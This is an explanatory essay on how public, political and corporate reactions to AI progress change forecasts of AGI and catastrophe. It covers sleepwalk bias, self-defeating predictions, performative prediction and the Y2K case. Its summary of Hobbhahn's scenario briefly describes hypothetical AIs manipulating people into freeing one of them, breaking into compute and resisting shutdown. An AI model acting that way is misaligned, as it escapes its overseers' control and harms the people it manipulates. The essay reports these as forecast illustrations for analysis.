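# How society's response to AI progress changes forecasts about AGI

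## What it means to forecast AI with society held fixed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Forecasters try to estimate when it will arrive, what will follow, and how likely a catastrophe is. The answers depend partly on the technology and partly on how voters, journalists, legislators and AI companies respond as it improves. Many forecasts leave out this response and describe AI advancing year after year while people carry on much as before.

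Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022) contains a clear example. Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote a decade-by-decade story of what he would expect if the computing power for economy-transforming AI arrived around 2036. In the story's 2030s, a hacker collective steals a drug company's AI model and publishes it in the name of democracy. Someone uses the model to make a lethal pathogen and releases it at the Dubai airport, killing about 1,000 people. The outbreak ends only because the virus kills its hosts faster than it can spread, and a slightly different pathogen could have killed up to two billion. The public condemns the hackers, but legislators pass no major law, and people forget the incident within a week.

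In the same decade, a language model with internet access apparently tries to found a cult among isolated people, many of them living near its data centre, so that they will free it. A medical AI breaks into a cluster of processors and resists shutdown until people destroy the whole facility. Hobbhahn wrote that news of such events would fade as quickly as news of an oil spill in the 2010s or a crypto scam in 2022, because the people reading it would be the same as before despite the new technology.

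The philosopher Stefan Schubert found this implausible. He had earlier coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He replied that an oil spill is a well-understood kind of accident, which upsets people but does not normally make them expect a series of further spills. The harm in Hobbhahn's story comes from a technology that is new, poorly understood and substantially more powerful every year, so people who read about one incident would have good reason to fear the next.

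At least one real event has gone roughly the way Hobbhahn described. In July 2026 a small Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Human operators had sent it there, but an onboard chip chose the final target. Despite this novelty, the news got only a few paragraphs in a few places, according to The Spectator's opinion column *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026). The columnist counted 156 articles about hosepipe bans that weekend, though the column called the count unscientific. The case differs from Schubert's because readers could treat the deaths as one more episode in a long war, and the drone attacked the place its operators had sent it to attack. An AI system that killed people in peacetime, against its makers' wishes, would be harder to treat as routine.

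### Endogenous responses

In a forecast with society held fixed, AI advances but public attention, policy and company conduct stay as they are. Economists call a quantity endogenous when a model determines it and exogenous when the modeller sets it from outside. An endogenous response to AI is a change in what people, firms or governments do that AI progress causes, so a forecast of that progress has to include it. For example, a forecast that includes the release of a pathogen in Dubai should also include what governments do the week after.

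Responses can travel through several channels:

- Public attention turns AI from a specialist subject into one that voters and customers care about.
- Media scrutiny brings failures to light and obliges companies to answer for them.
- Governments become involved by testing models, setting conditions on their release or restricting them outright.
- Companies regulate themselves when they delay a model or limit its uses, whether from conviction or from fear of lawsuits.
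- Other people use AI defensively, for instance to find and repair software flaws before an attacker's AI exploits them.

Society's response to AI progress may not be cautious. In Hobbhahn's story, India, Brazil and many Southeast Asian states see AI as their chance to move up in the world economy, so they invest heavily and neglect safety. This is as much an endogenous response as a ban would be, and a forecaster who leaves it out will underestimate the risk.

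One can argue for including society in AI forecasts without thinking AI is especially dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world much as earlier technologies did. It rejects technological determinism, the view that a technology sets its own course and society merely adapts, and stresses the role of institutions in shaping AI's path. The essay also predicts that transformative effects will come slowly, but that is a separate claim, since institutions can shape fast technologies as well as slow ones.

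### AGI, existential risk and takeoff

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Stricter definitions require AI to do every intellectual task that professionals perform, so the date of AGI depends on the last task AI masters, however trivial. Alexander's definition is more useful for discussing society's response, because people would notice AI that could do 90% of these jobs well before it mastered the last task.

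Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the power to shape its own future. People can also lose that power gradually, by handing one decision after another to AI systems. In Hobbhahn's story, AI systems make most decisions, large and small, by the 2050s, and people have in effect given up control. The public may have no single event to react to when control is lost this way.

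Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts days to months. The speed matters because people need time to notice a danger, argue about it and act. A forecaster loses little by holding society fixed during a takeoff that lasts a weekend, but doing so for one that lasts five years leaves out any political response in that time.

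### The assumption of an inattentive humanity

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, called this habit the assumption of an inattentive humanity in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023). The assumption is that society will fail to anticipate the risks of AI until it is too late, or will do little about them. Barnett wrote this in November 2023, after a year in which politicians and the press had paid AI a great deal of attention although it had so far done little harm. He cited Hobbhahn's story because it stated the assumption explicitly. Most writers, Barnett observed, leave it implicit, describing one capability after another without mentioning legislators, judges or reporters.

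Some older stories had a reason to assume that society would not respond. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team combines its own insights with published ones and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion follows, which Yudkowsky expected to take weeks or hours. As Barnett pointed out, it makes sense that nobody in this scenario rushes to regulate AI, because AI has no large effects on the world until just before the end. Secrecy and speed explain the inattention, but AI has in fact developed in public, as commercial products. A forecaster who accepts this needs another reason to expect inattention.

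In a comment on Barnett's post, JWS suggested why so many writers had left society out of their forecasts. Much of the early work came from a circle in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members, JWS wrote, leaned libertarian and expected little of governments. They also avoided discussing politics, treated AI risk as a technical problem, and often believed in a takeoff too fast for governments to matter. JWS admitted that this description of libertarians was an overly broad stereotype. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, questioned the point about politics. JWS had blamed the essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* for the avoidance, but Finnveden argued that it asks readers to avoid gratuitous partisan digs and does not tell them to be apolitical.

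Barnett said that he broadly shared the libertarian leanings but drew the opposite conclusion from them. Someone who thinks governments tend to overregulate should expect them to regulate a frightening new technology, sometimes badly, and should include that regulation in a forecast.

It is not always clear what counts as a response to AI itself. Barnett thought the timing of the political activity in 2023 suggested that its main cause was the impressive new language models rather than any special push by effective altruists, whose movement had funded work on AI risk for years. Ulrik Horn replied that this funding and work might be part of the reason politicians were acting. Siebe Rozendal added that the groundwork had made it easy for eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to read up on the arguments and voice their concerns. These accounts are compatible, since the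 models may have caused the alarm while the campaigners supplied arguments and proposals that were ready to use. If so, a forecaster who expects society to respond "by default" is also assuming that the campaigners will keep working, and ought to include that assumption in the forecast.

### Whether, when and to what effect

The society Hobbhahn imagines does respond to AI, but only to a limited extent. The public demands regulation of AI companies, much as people demanded regulation of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments pass laws that improve their approval ratings but achieve almost nothing else. Officials spend their time on scams, hacks and liability disputes, and lawmakers add provisions on inequality and autonomous weapons to a bill that was meant to require audits of AI systems. Lawmakers also know that the companies can move to whichever country treats them best.

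Schubert disagreed with this part too. He thought economic incentives were weaker and governments stronger than Hobbhahn did, and he did not accept that governments' efforts would be as misdirected as Hobbhahn expected. He also noted that how much people worry is largely separate from how capable their governments are, and that Hobbhahn was pessimistic about both. One could therefore agree with Schubert about how much people will worry but with Hobbhahn about how well laws will work.

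It helps, then, to ask three things separately: whether society responds, whether it responds in time, and whether the response reduces the danger.

Public concern about AI does not guarantee a response. The LessWrong essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites polling in which 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers and only 15% think there is enough regulation now. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. The essay contrasts these figures with a stalled AI bill in Britain, a European Union AI Act that lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down, and recent US federal policy that has removed barriers for the industry. Such polls record what people favour when asked, and favouring a policy is a much weaker commitment than changing one's vote over it.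 Harrison Durland, commenting on Barnett's post, wanted case studies or base rates for how often political talk leads to real action. He feared that governments would delay or dilute their measures, or aim them at lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis.

Whether a response comes in time depends on the lead time, the interval between when people widely recognise a danger and when action no longer helps. A law that takes three years to pass can help in a ten-year takeoff but not in a six-month one. In a note added to his story in April 2023, Hobbhahn wrote that its timelines were too long and that many events he had placed in the 2030s would probably happen before 2030. Faster progress leaves less time to act, although it may also be harder to ignore.

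A prompt response can still fail or do damage. Barnett's example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. It banned bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, even to make copies that infringed nobody's rights. Some critics argue that the ban has made computer systems less secure by discouraging cryptography research around the world, while doing little to stop piracy.

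How much regulation can help with AI depends heavily on the difficulty of alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If alignment is hard enough, no ordinary amount of regulation will suffice, however early it comes. Barnett saw no strong evidence that alignment is that hard, and Greg Colbourn, another commenter, saw none that it is easier. JWS argued that if alignment is very difficult and AGI is near, a bad law merely fails to prevent the disaster. But if there is more time and alignment turns out to be fairly easy, a law that backfires could be a bigger worry than alignment itself.

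### When holding society fixed is legitimate

An engineer who reports that a dam will fail within ten years unless somebody repairs it is holding society fixed. This is reasonable, because the town council needs that information to decide whether to repair the dam. The forecast is conditional, so it stays true even if the council reads it and repairs the dam. For this reason, the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making more conditional predictions about catastrophes.

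The engineer has estimated P(disaster | no new response), the probability of disaster given that there is no new response. Someone placing a bet needs P(disaster), which takes into account everything people may do. The two are equal if no response will come or if the response will make no difference. The conditional probability is higher when people are likely to act and their action helps, but it can be lower when they are likely to respond by racing each other.

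The mistake is to present a conditional estimate as a forecast of what will happen. JWS had two models in mind, *Bio Anchors* and *A Compute-Centric Framework*, both from the funder Open Philanthropy. The first estimates when the computing power to train transformative AI will become affordable, and the second estimates how fast takeoff will be. JWS wrote that neither has any "socio-political levers" and that such models should carry that qualification up front, "in glowing neon letters". JWS also wanted estimates of existential risk to use the effectiveness of governance and the attention of politicians and the public as inputs.

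Hobbhahn's story describes the world he would expect if transformative AI came on a particular schedule. He did not ask readers to assume that people would forget a thousand deaths in a week. He thought that much of what he described followed fairly directly from more powerful AI combined with "basic social dynamics and incentives", so the forgetting was a prediction about people, and Schubert was entitled to dispute it.

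## Predictions, warnings and forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose a biosecurity expert gives a 30% chance that a pathogen designed with AI will cause a pandemic by 2040. The meaning of this forecast depends on what the expert assumes other people will do.

An expert's statement that a pandemic has a 30% chance of happening can be read in three ways. If it is a warning, it means that the chance is 30% unless people act. The expert may privately believe that they will act, and may be writing to make sure they do. If it is a conditional forecast, it gives the chance under a stated assumption, such as that no law ever requires companies selling synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. If it is an all-things-considered prediction, 30% is the probability at which the expert would bet, after taking account of everything people are likely to do, including passing such a law.

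Suppose that governments require the checks in 2030 and no pandemic comes. That outcome doesn't contradict the warning, because people acted. The conditional forecast can't be scored, because its condition was never met, but the all-things-considered prediction still can be. One decade without a pandemic is weak evidence against a forecast of 30%, but if the expert makes many such forecasts and only 5% of them come true, the expert has been too pessimistic.

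Whether a reader should adjust the 30% also depends on whether it is a warning or an all-things-considered prediction. If it is a warning, someone who thinks governments are bound to do something can sensibly lower it to 15%. A prediction of that kind already includes the governments' response, so lowering it would count that response twice. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* illustrates this with the footballer Mohamed Salah, who did not take Liverpool's being favourites as a reason to stop scoring goals, since the odds already assumed that he would try.

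A warning is a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts, but speakers often don't specify what "nobody acts" means. For example, some DNA companies already voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences, and readers may differ on whether a warning assumes those checks continue. The clearest convention is to assume that existing precautions continue and nobody adds new ones.

Forecasters sometimes have a motive to leave it unclear whether they are predicting or warning. According to the same essay, climate scientists tend to sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers, perhaps because they fear that a forecast that allowed for future cuts in emissions would calm the worries that are producing the cuts. Schubert thinks many forecasts are too gloomy because forecasters mix warnings with predictions in this way.

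### Prophecies that undo themselves

Economists and sociologists studied the effects of announced predictions long before anyone forecast AGI. In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it wrong (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

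The best-known account, the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), concerns the opposite effect. Merton told a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that causes behaviour which makes it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

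In a footnote, Merton described the counterpart of the self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails. It is now usually called a self-defeating prediction, one that becomes less likely to come true because people believe it. The footnote cites Merton's 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which uses a prediction by Karl Marx as an example. Marx predicted that wealth would become ever more concentrated and the masses ever poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, and workers organised and bargained collectively, which slowed the process Marx had described.

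In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", whether the prediction helps to cause the event or to prevent it. He chose the name because the oracle's prophecy helped to cause the events that fulfilled it. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that the effect doesn't require human beings. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) reports his counterexample, an automatic fire-control system. If the system's computer predicts that a missile will miss and corrects its course, the prediction fails through ordinary physics. The effect requires only that the prediction feed back into the process, which can happen through an electronic circuit or a political institution such as a parliament.

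This feedback makes it hard to judge forecasters by their results. Whoever started the rumour about the bank could cite its collapse as proof of having been right, although the bank was solvent beforehand. When a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it looks like a false alarm afterwards.

### A public forecast that allows for its own effect

Morgenstern's pessimism raised the question of whether a forecaster can find a number that will still be correct after everyone has heard it and reacted. Two papers in 1954 concluded that such a number exists under certain conditions. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a market in which suppliers plan output based partly on the price a forecaster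 announces.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes the effect of a public prediction with the equation p = R(P), where P is the public prediction, p is the actual outcome, and R is the reaction, the rule by which the announcement affects the outcome. A public prediction is correct when it equals the outcome, so that R(P) = P. Mathematicians call such a value of P a fixed point of R.

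As an invented example, suppose that the actual risk of a disaster is 40% minus 0.3 times the announced risk, because people take more precautions when the announcement is more alarming. If the forecaster announces 40%, people take enough precautions to bring the risk down to 28%. If the forecaster announces 28% instead, people relax a little and the risk is 31.6%. Neither announcement is correct. To find the one that is, set the announced and actual risks equal:

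P = 0.40 − 0.3P, so 1.3P = 0.40, and P = 0.40/1.3, or about 31%.

A forecaster who announces 31% will cause just enough precaution to make the risk 31%. No other number has this property.

The argument does not depend on these figures. If the forecaster announces a risk of 0%, the actual risk cannot be lower, and if the forecaster announces 100%, it cannot be higher. So if the actual risk changes continuously with the announced risk, the two must be equal for at least one announcement. For forecasts of several numbers at once, the 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some forecast will match the outcome if the reaction is continuous and the quantities stay within bounds. A commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* used the same argument to deny that self-defeating forecasts are paradoxical in ordinary cases, such as forecasting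 degrees of warming. Grunberg still maintained in 1986 that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative.

Finding the correct number is much harder than knowing that one exists because, as Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster must know the public's whole reaction, including how far people will believe the announcement. If the public in the example gives the forecast only half the weight assumed, the correct figure becomes 0.40/1.15, or about 35%, and a forecaster who announces 31% will be wrong by more than four percentage points. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct forecast may not even exist, in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

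A forecaster who does not know how people will react might try to find the fixed point by repeated correction. In the example, this works quickly. After announcing 40% and seeing a risk of 28%, the forecaster announces 28%, then 31.6%, then 30.5%, and settles near 31%. But if people react more strongly, each correction can increase the error. Suppose the actual risk is 90% minus 1.25 times the announced risk, and never below zero. The correct forecast is 40%, but a forecaster who starts at 44% will then announce 35%, then 46%, then 32%. Repeated correction also requires the situation to recur, as it does for a central bank that can revise its inflation forecast every quarter. Someone forecasting the arrival of AGI may get only one attempt.

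A forecast's effect also depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who act against what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. A forecast that nobody will prevent some disaster may prompt hermits to step in, which defeats the forecast, but it gives trackers a reason to do nothing. If everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can be possible even where no correct private one is, because the announcement determines what they do. Merton described how two nations convinced that war was inevitable would respond to each other's preparations until war became likely. An AI company that would slow down only if its rivals did is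 in a similar position, so a confident forecast of a race could help to start one.

### When no single number is true

Simon's 1954 result requires voters' reaction to a published forecast to be continuous. No electorate strictly satisfies this, since votes change one person at a time, and critics of the proof have objected to its use of continuous variables. The objection hardly matters when millions of voters switch at slightly different forecast values, because each step is so small, but it matters a great deal if they all switch at the same value.

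Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts. The law requires the government to act if the official forecast is 20% or more, and otherwise the government does nothing. Any forecast of 20% or more therefore lowers the risk to 10%, while any forecast below 20% leaves it at 30%. Even a forecaster who understands the situation perfectly cannot announce a figure that matches the resulting risk.

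Institutions often use such thresholds. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold. Near that threshold, a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets help, and so make a large difference to the result.

A conditional forecast avoids the problem, as it did for the engineer with the failing dam. The forecaster can announce that the risk is 30% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts, and both figures hold whatever the government decides. The two figures are also more useful to the government than any single figure, because they show how much acting would reduce the risk.

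Someone who wants to bet on the disaster still needs to know how likely the government is to act. If officials act only on the 30% figure, the forecaster can add an overall prediction of 10% without affecting their decision. If they look at the overall prediction, the old difficulty returns, since 10% would reassure them and they would do nothing. Conditional forecasts therefore work best when decision-makers agree to act on the conditional figures.

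Conditional forecasts, such as a 30% risk if the government does not restrict AI and a 10% risk if it does, have two other weaknesses. First, once the government has acted, nobody can check directly what would have happened if it had not, so the 30% figure goes untested. Second, governments are more likely to restrict AI after seeing alarming evidence, so the cases where they do may be more dangerous on average, even if every restriction helps. A forecaster should say whether the 10% figure describes the effect of acting or the risk to expect on learning that the government has acted.

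### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers took up these questions because their models make predictions about people on a large scale. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 2020) gave the subject its name and much of its mathematics. A prediction is performative if making it, or acting on it, changes the outcome being predicted. In standard machine-learning theory, a model is trained on examples and then applied to new cases from the same source. When predictions are performative, using the model changes that source. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data, deploy it, and then find that the data have shifted in response.

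The theory represents this shift with a distribution map, a function that takes a model and gives the pattern of cases that would arise if people used that model. It generalizes the reaction R in the earlier equation. One of the original examples is a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the score the model gives it. The more the score influences the coin, the further the best model is from the one that would be best if the score had no influence.

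A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own predictions bring about. The 31% forecast in the first numerical example is stable because 31% is the best estimate of the risk once people have reacted to the forecast. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) explain that stability is appealing because it ends a "cat-and-mouse game" in which developers keep updating a model because each update makes it out of date. They also note that a forecast about the spread of a disease can prompt drastic public health measures and then look mistaken in hindsight, largely because of those measures.

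A stable model can have a higher error than a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would itself bring about. In the first example, suppose a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it does not. Announcing the stable forecast of 31% brings an average penalty of about 0.213. Announcing 34% brings a slightly lower one, about 0.211, even though the actual risk is then just under 30%. The higher forecast prompts more precautions, which make the disaster rarer and the outcome easier to predict.

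Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means it rewards forecasters for stating their honest probability when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The example shows that this guarantee can fail when the forecast does affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* makes the same point, and a comment on that post explains that a forecaster can gain points both by being more accurate and by making the world more predictable.

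*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that methods for finding stable models sometimes lead to the model with the highest error. Perdomo later gave a simple example in which no single announced probability is correct. The event's actual probability is one percentage point above the announced probability if the announcement is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number will be right on average, but this forecast is almost as uninformative as a coin toss. Announcing 0% or 100% scores far better, because the event then almost never or almost always happens. These two announcements score equally well, so the scoring rule gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 0%, even if the event is a catastrophe that announcing 0% would almost certainly prevent.

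A forecaster can use the same random method with the government that has the 20% threshold. Half the time the forecaster announces 20% and the risk is 10%, and half the time the forecaster announces just under 20% and the risk is 30%. The average announcement and the average risk are both 20%. Perdomo proved that forecasters can efficiently find such predictions however sharply people react, given enough cases to learn from. This is useful for a school system with thousands of students but of little use for a single catastrophe, because every individual announcement is wrong by ten points.

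*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between needing a prediction to be accurate and wanting it to influence events. A doctor who predicts heart disease hopes that treatment will prove the prediction wrong. Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe usually hopes the warning will help prevent it, so it would be odd to judge the warning only by whether the catastrophe happened.

### Reacting to forecasts and reacting to events

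People may leave a village because a hydrologist has forecast a flood, or because they can see the river rising. Work on self-defeating predictions mainly concerns reactions to the forecast. The villagers would react to the rising water even if the forecast had never been published.

A forecast that leaves out society's response can be badly wrong even if nobody reads it, because people react to events as well as to forecasts. Most AI forecasts have few readers, and few of those readers run governments. But after an attack like the one in Hobbhahn's story, health ministers would react to the deaths whether or not they had heard of Hobbhahn.

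The two kinds of reaction need separate calculations. To adapt the first example, suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 40% with society held fixed, and people's reactions to visible events such as accidents will lower it by ten percentage points. A forecaster who keeps the forecast private should then predict 30%. If publishing the forecast would lower the risk further, by 0.3 times the announced figure, the correct public forecast is 0.30/1.3, or about 23%. The fixed-point calculation accounts only for the step from 30% to 23%. The step from 40% to 30% depends on how people behave when technology frightens them, which the forecaster cannot derive from a theorem. According to Palacio-Vera, Grunberg and Modigliani themselves concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events lie in making the private prediction.

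People can react to a forecast before anything has gone wrong, but they can't react to an event until it has happened and they have noticed it. If takeoff lasts only a few days, people may act early enough only if they act on forecasts.

Responses to forecasts and responses to events often mix. In Merton's parable the first depositors acted on a rumour, but their queues were an event that any passer-by could see. Forecasts also affect how people interpret events. Merton began from the sociologist W. I. Thomas's principle that people respond to what a situation means to them as well as to its objective features. Someone who has read warnings about AI may take the first serious accident as a sign of worse to come, while others may see an isolated malfunction. The disagreement between Barnett and his commenters over what caused the political activity of 2023 is partly about this effect.

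## The claim that people overestimate how far society sleepwalks into disaster

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) illustrated sleepwalk bias with cases in which forecasters underestimated people's efforts to prevent disaster. Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, environmentalists predicted that resources would run out, and many people feared that computers would fail in the year 2000. Schubert thought that in most or all such cases, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked with determination and ingenuity to prevent it.

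Schubert argued that people under pressure often prevent disasters, and that forecasters often fail to account for this, so their forecasts of disaster are too pessimistic on average. Because the bias is common, he thought people who study existential risk probably have it too, which gives them some reason to worry less. He was least sure of this last step, since these people have thought about the subject at length and may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it.

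He proposed two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than predicting how people will react to it. A forecaster can easily extend a graph of a city's water use until it exceeds the supply. It is harder to predict the higher prices, repaired pipes and rationing that would come first, because that takes some knowledge of the city's engineers and politicians, as well as guesswork.

The other cause is that people confuse warnings with predictions. Schubert suggested that forecasters who hope to prevent a disaster might encourage this confusion by flatly predicting it. A flat prediction is more alarming than a warning that disaster will follow "if no action is taken", because everyone knows that somebody will take action.

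Gloomy published forecasts are only weak evidence that forecasters underestimate how much people will act to prevent disaster. A forecaster who has merely extended a trend is mistaken, but a campaigner who publicly gives a 40% chance of disaster, while privately expecting enough action to bring it down to 15%, may not be.

Schubert called sleepwalk bias a pro tanto reason for less worry, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. He told a commenter that stronger considerations might point the other way, and that people might on balance be too optimistic about existential risk. He also warned against treating the idea as a reason to do less.

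### When people are likely to sleepwalk

In April 2016 Schubert added a list of circumstances in which he did expect people to sleepwalk:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
2. It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it. Schubert's examples were the financial crisis and possibly AGI.
3. People can see the danger, but it is not vivid enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. His example was climate change.
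4. People are in conflict, as before the First World War, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost, as with climate change.
5. The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

People can fail to notice a danger in time because it develops quickly, is uncertain or isn't vivid. Even after they notice it, conflict, free-riding or technical difficulty can keep them from dealing with it.

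Schubert guessed that forecasters do not distinguish enough between dangers that people will sleepwalk into and those they will not. Suppose, for illustration, that people act in time against 90% of slow, visible dangers and 20% of fast, hidden ones, while forecasters expect 50% and 40%. The forecasters are then much too pessimistic about the slow dangers and too optimistic about the fast ones. If Schubert is right, taking a fixed amount off every forecast of disaster cannot correct for sleepwalk bias. He concluded that forecasters should model how much sleepwalking is likely for each risk separately.

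### Related claims about foresight

The cartoonist Scott Adams went further with his Law of Slow-Moving Disasters, which holds that people always find a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster they can see coming. His examples were famine, nuclear war, running out of oil and the US government's debt. Commenters on Schubert's essay disputed some of these. One noted that a shrinking deficit still adds to the debt. Another objected that people had not really found a way to avoid nuclear war, since the Cold War had several close calls and ended with a Soviet collapse that surprised everyone.

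Schubert replied that sleepwalk bias is about how outcomes compare with what people expected, whereas Adams's law is only about outcomes. If forecasters expect half of all visible, slow-moving disasters to happen and only a third do, they have sleepwalk bias even though Adams's law is false.

Schubert later linked his idea to the social theorist Jon Elster, writing in a comment on Tadepalli (2022), *General equilibrium thinking*, that Elster thinks we underrate how much people change their plans when circumstances change. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster calls this the younger sibling syndrome, after the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's remark that we spontaneously view other people as younger siblings. We tend to picture others as set in their habits, even though we know that we ourselves deliberate. Elster's main example is pig farming. When prices are high, each farmer raises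 more pigs for the following year, assuming that the others will carry on as before. The price then collapses because they have all raised more.

The pig farmers were too optimistic, so the syndrome does not always make people too pessimistic. Elster also describes how Chicago's school system decided in 1996 to punish badly performing schools and did not foresee that teachers would respond by inflating grades. Sleepwalk bias is narrower than the syndrome because it concerns only reactions that would help avert a disaster.

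Optimism bias is the tendency to expect things to turn out better than the evidence warrants, especially for oneself. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Neil Weinstein, college students on average thought they were more likely than their classmates to own a home and less likely to develop a drinking problem. A person can have both optimism bias and sleepwalk bias, although the two seem to conflict. For example, a homeowner on a flood plain may believe that the council will never build a flood wall and also that his own house won't flood.

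Economists often assume too much foresight, the opposite of the mistake Schubert described. Many of their models use "rational expectations", the assumption that people behave as if the economist's model were the true one. The economist Noah Smith objects on his blog (Noahpinion, 2015) that every such model contains guesses about random events, so the assumption implies that everyone in the economy makes the same guesses as the economist. Elster describes a game that shows how far real people fall short of such foresight. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players reasoned perfectly and knew that the others did too, they would pick 0. In experiments the average is about 35, close to the best choice for someone who thinks everyone else picks at random.

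A forecaster can go wrong by assuming either that people will carry on as before or that they will prepare years ahead based on accurate probabilities. People in Elster's experiments think about what others will do, but usually only a step or two ahead.

### The year-2000 computer problem

The year-2000 problem, or Y2K, is the best documented of Schubert's cases. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might take 00 to mean 1900. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, chair of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, said he did not know whether the problem would be a "bump in the road" or set off a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999). In early 1999 the committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* found that national emergency planning for computer failures was only just beginning.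 The committee warned that people had to make greater efforts "to avert serious disruptions", according to Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions* (1999).

Governments did do more about Y2K as the date approached. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on it in December 1998, and John Koskinen, who led the American effort, said that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. Six months later, more than 170 countries attended the second meeting, and nearly all had begun a serious national effort. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate's Y2K committee, estimated American spending at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to $500 billion. When the date came, some Medicare payments were late, some credit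 card companies billed customers twice and a spy satellite worked less well, but nothing caused serious disruption.

The committee judged the effort justified. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had publicly doubted the danger since 1998, disagreed. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, because countries that did little had no significant problems either. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely.

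The Senate committee gave several explanations for these countries' good fortune. Countries that started late could copy the methods of earlier starters, and some turned their computers' clocks back as a temporary fix. Multinational companies had repaired their systems abroad. Many organisations switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby. The committee also noted that the United States relied more heavily on computers than other countries.

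Quiggin called this last explanation absurd for a country like Italy, where computers were everywhere. He argued that countries with older software should, if anything, have had more trouble. He also asked why Australia had not saved its money and copied others as Italy had. This is a good objection to Australia's spending but a weaker argument that the bug was harmless, since not every country can wait for another to do the work.

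Some failures may also have gone unreported. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett said there had been more trouble overseas than the press reported, because many people were too embarrassed to talk about it. His committee found that 32 countries had listed no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. However, a failure that an organisation can keep quiet about is probably not a catastrophe.

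One of the committee's findings counts against using Y2K as an example of sleepwalk bias. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Schubert's explanation requires forecasters to have judged the danger correctly and underestimated how people would respond, but they overestimated how many embedded chips would fail.

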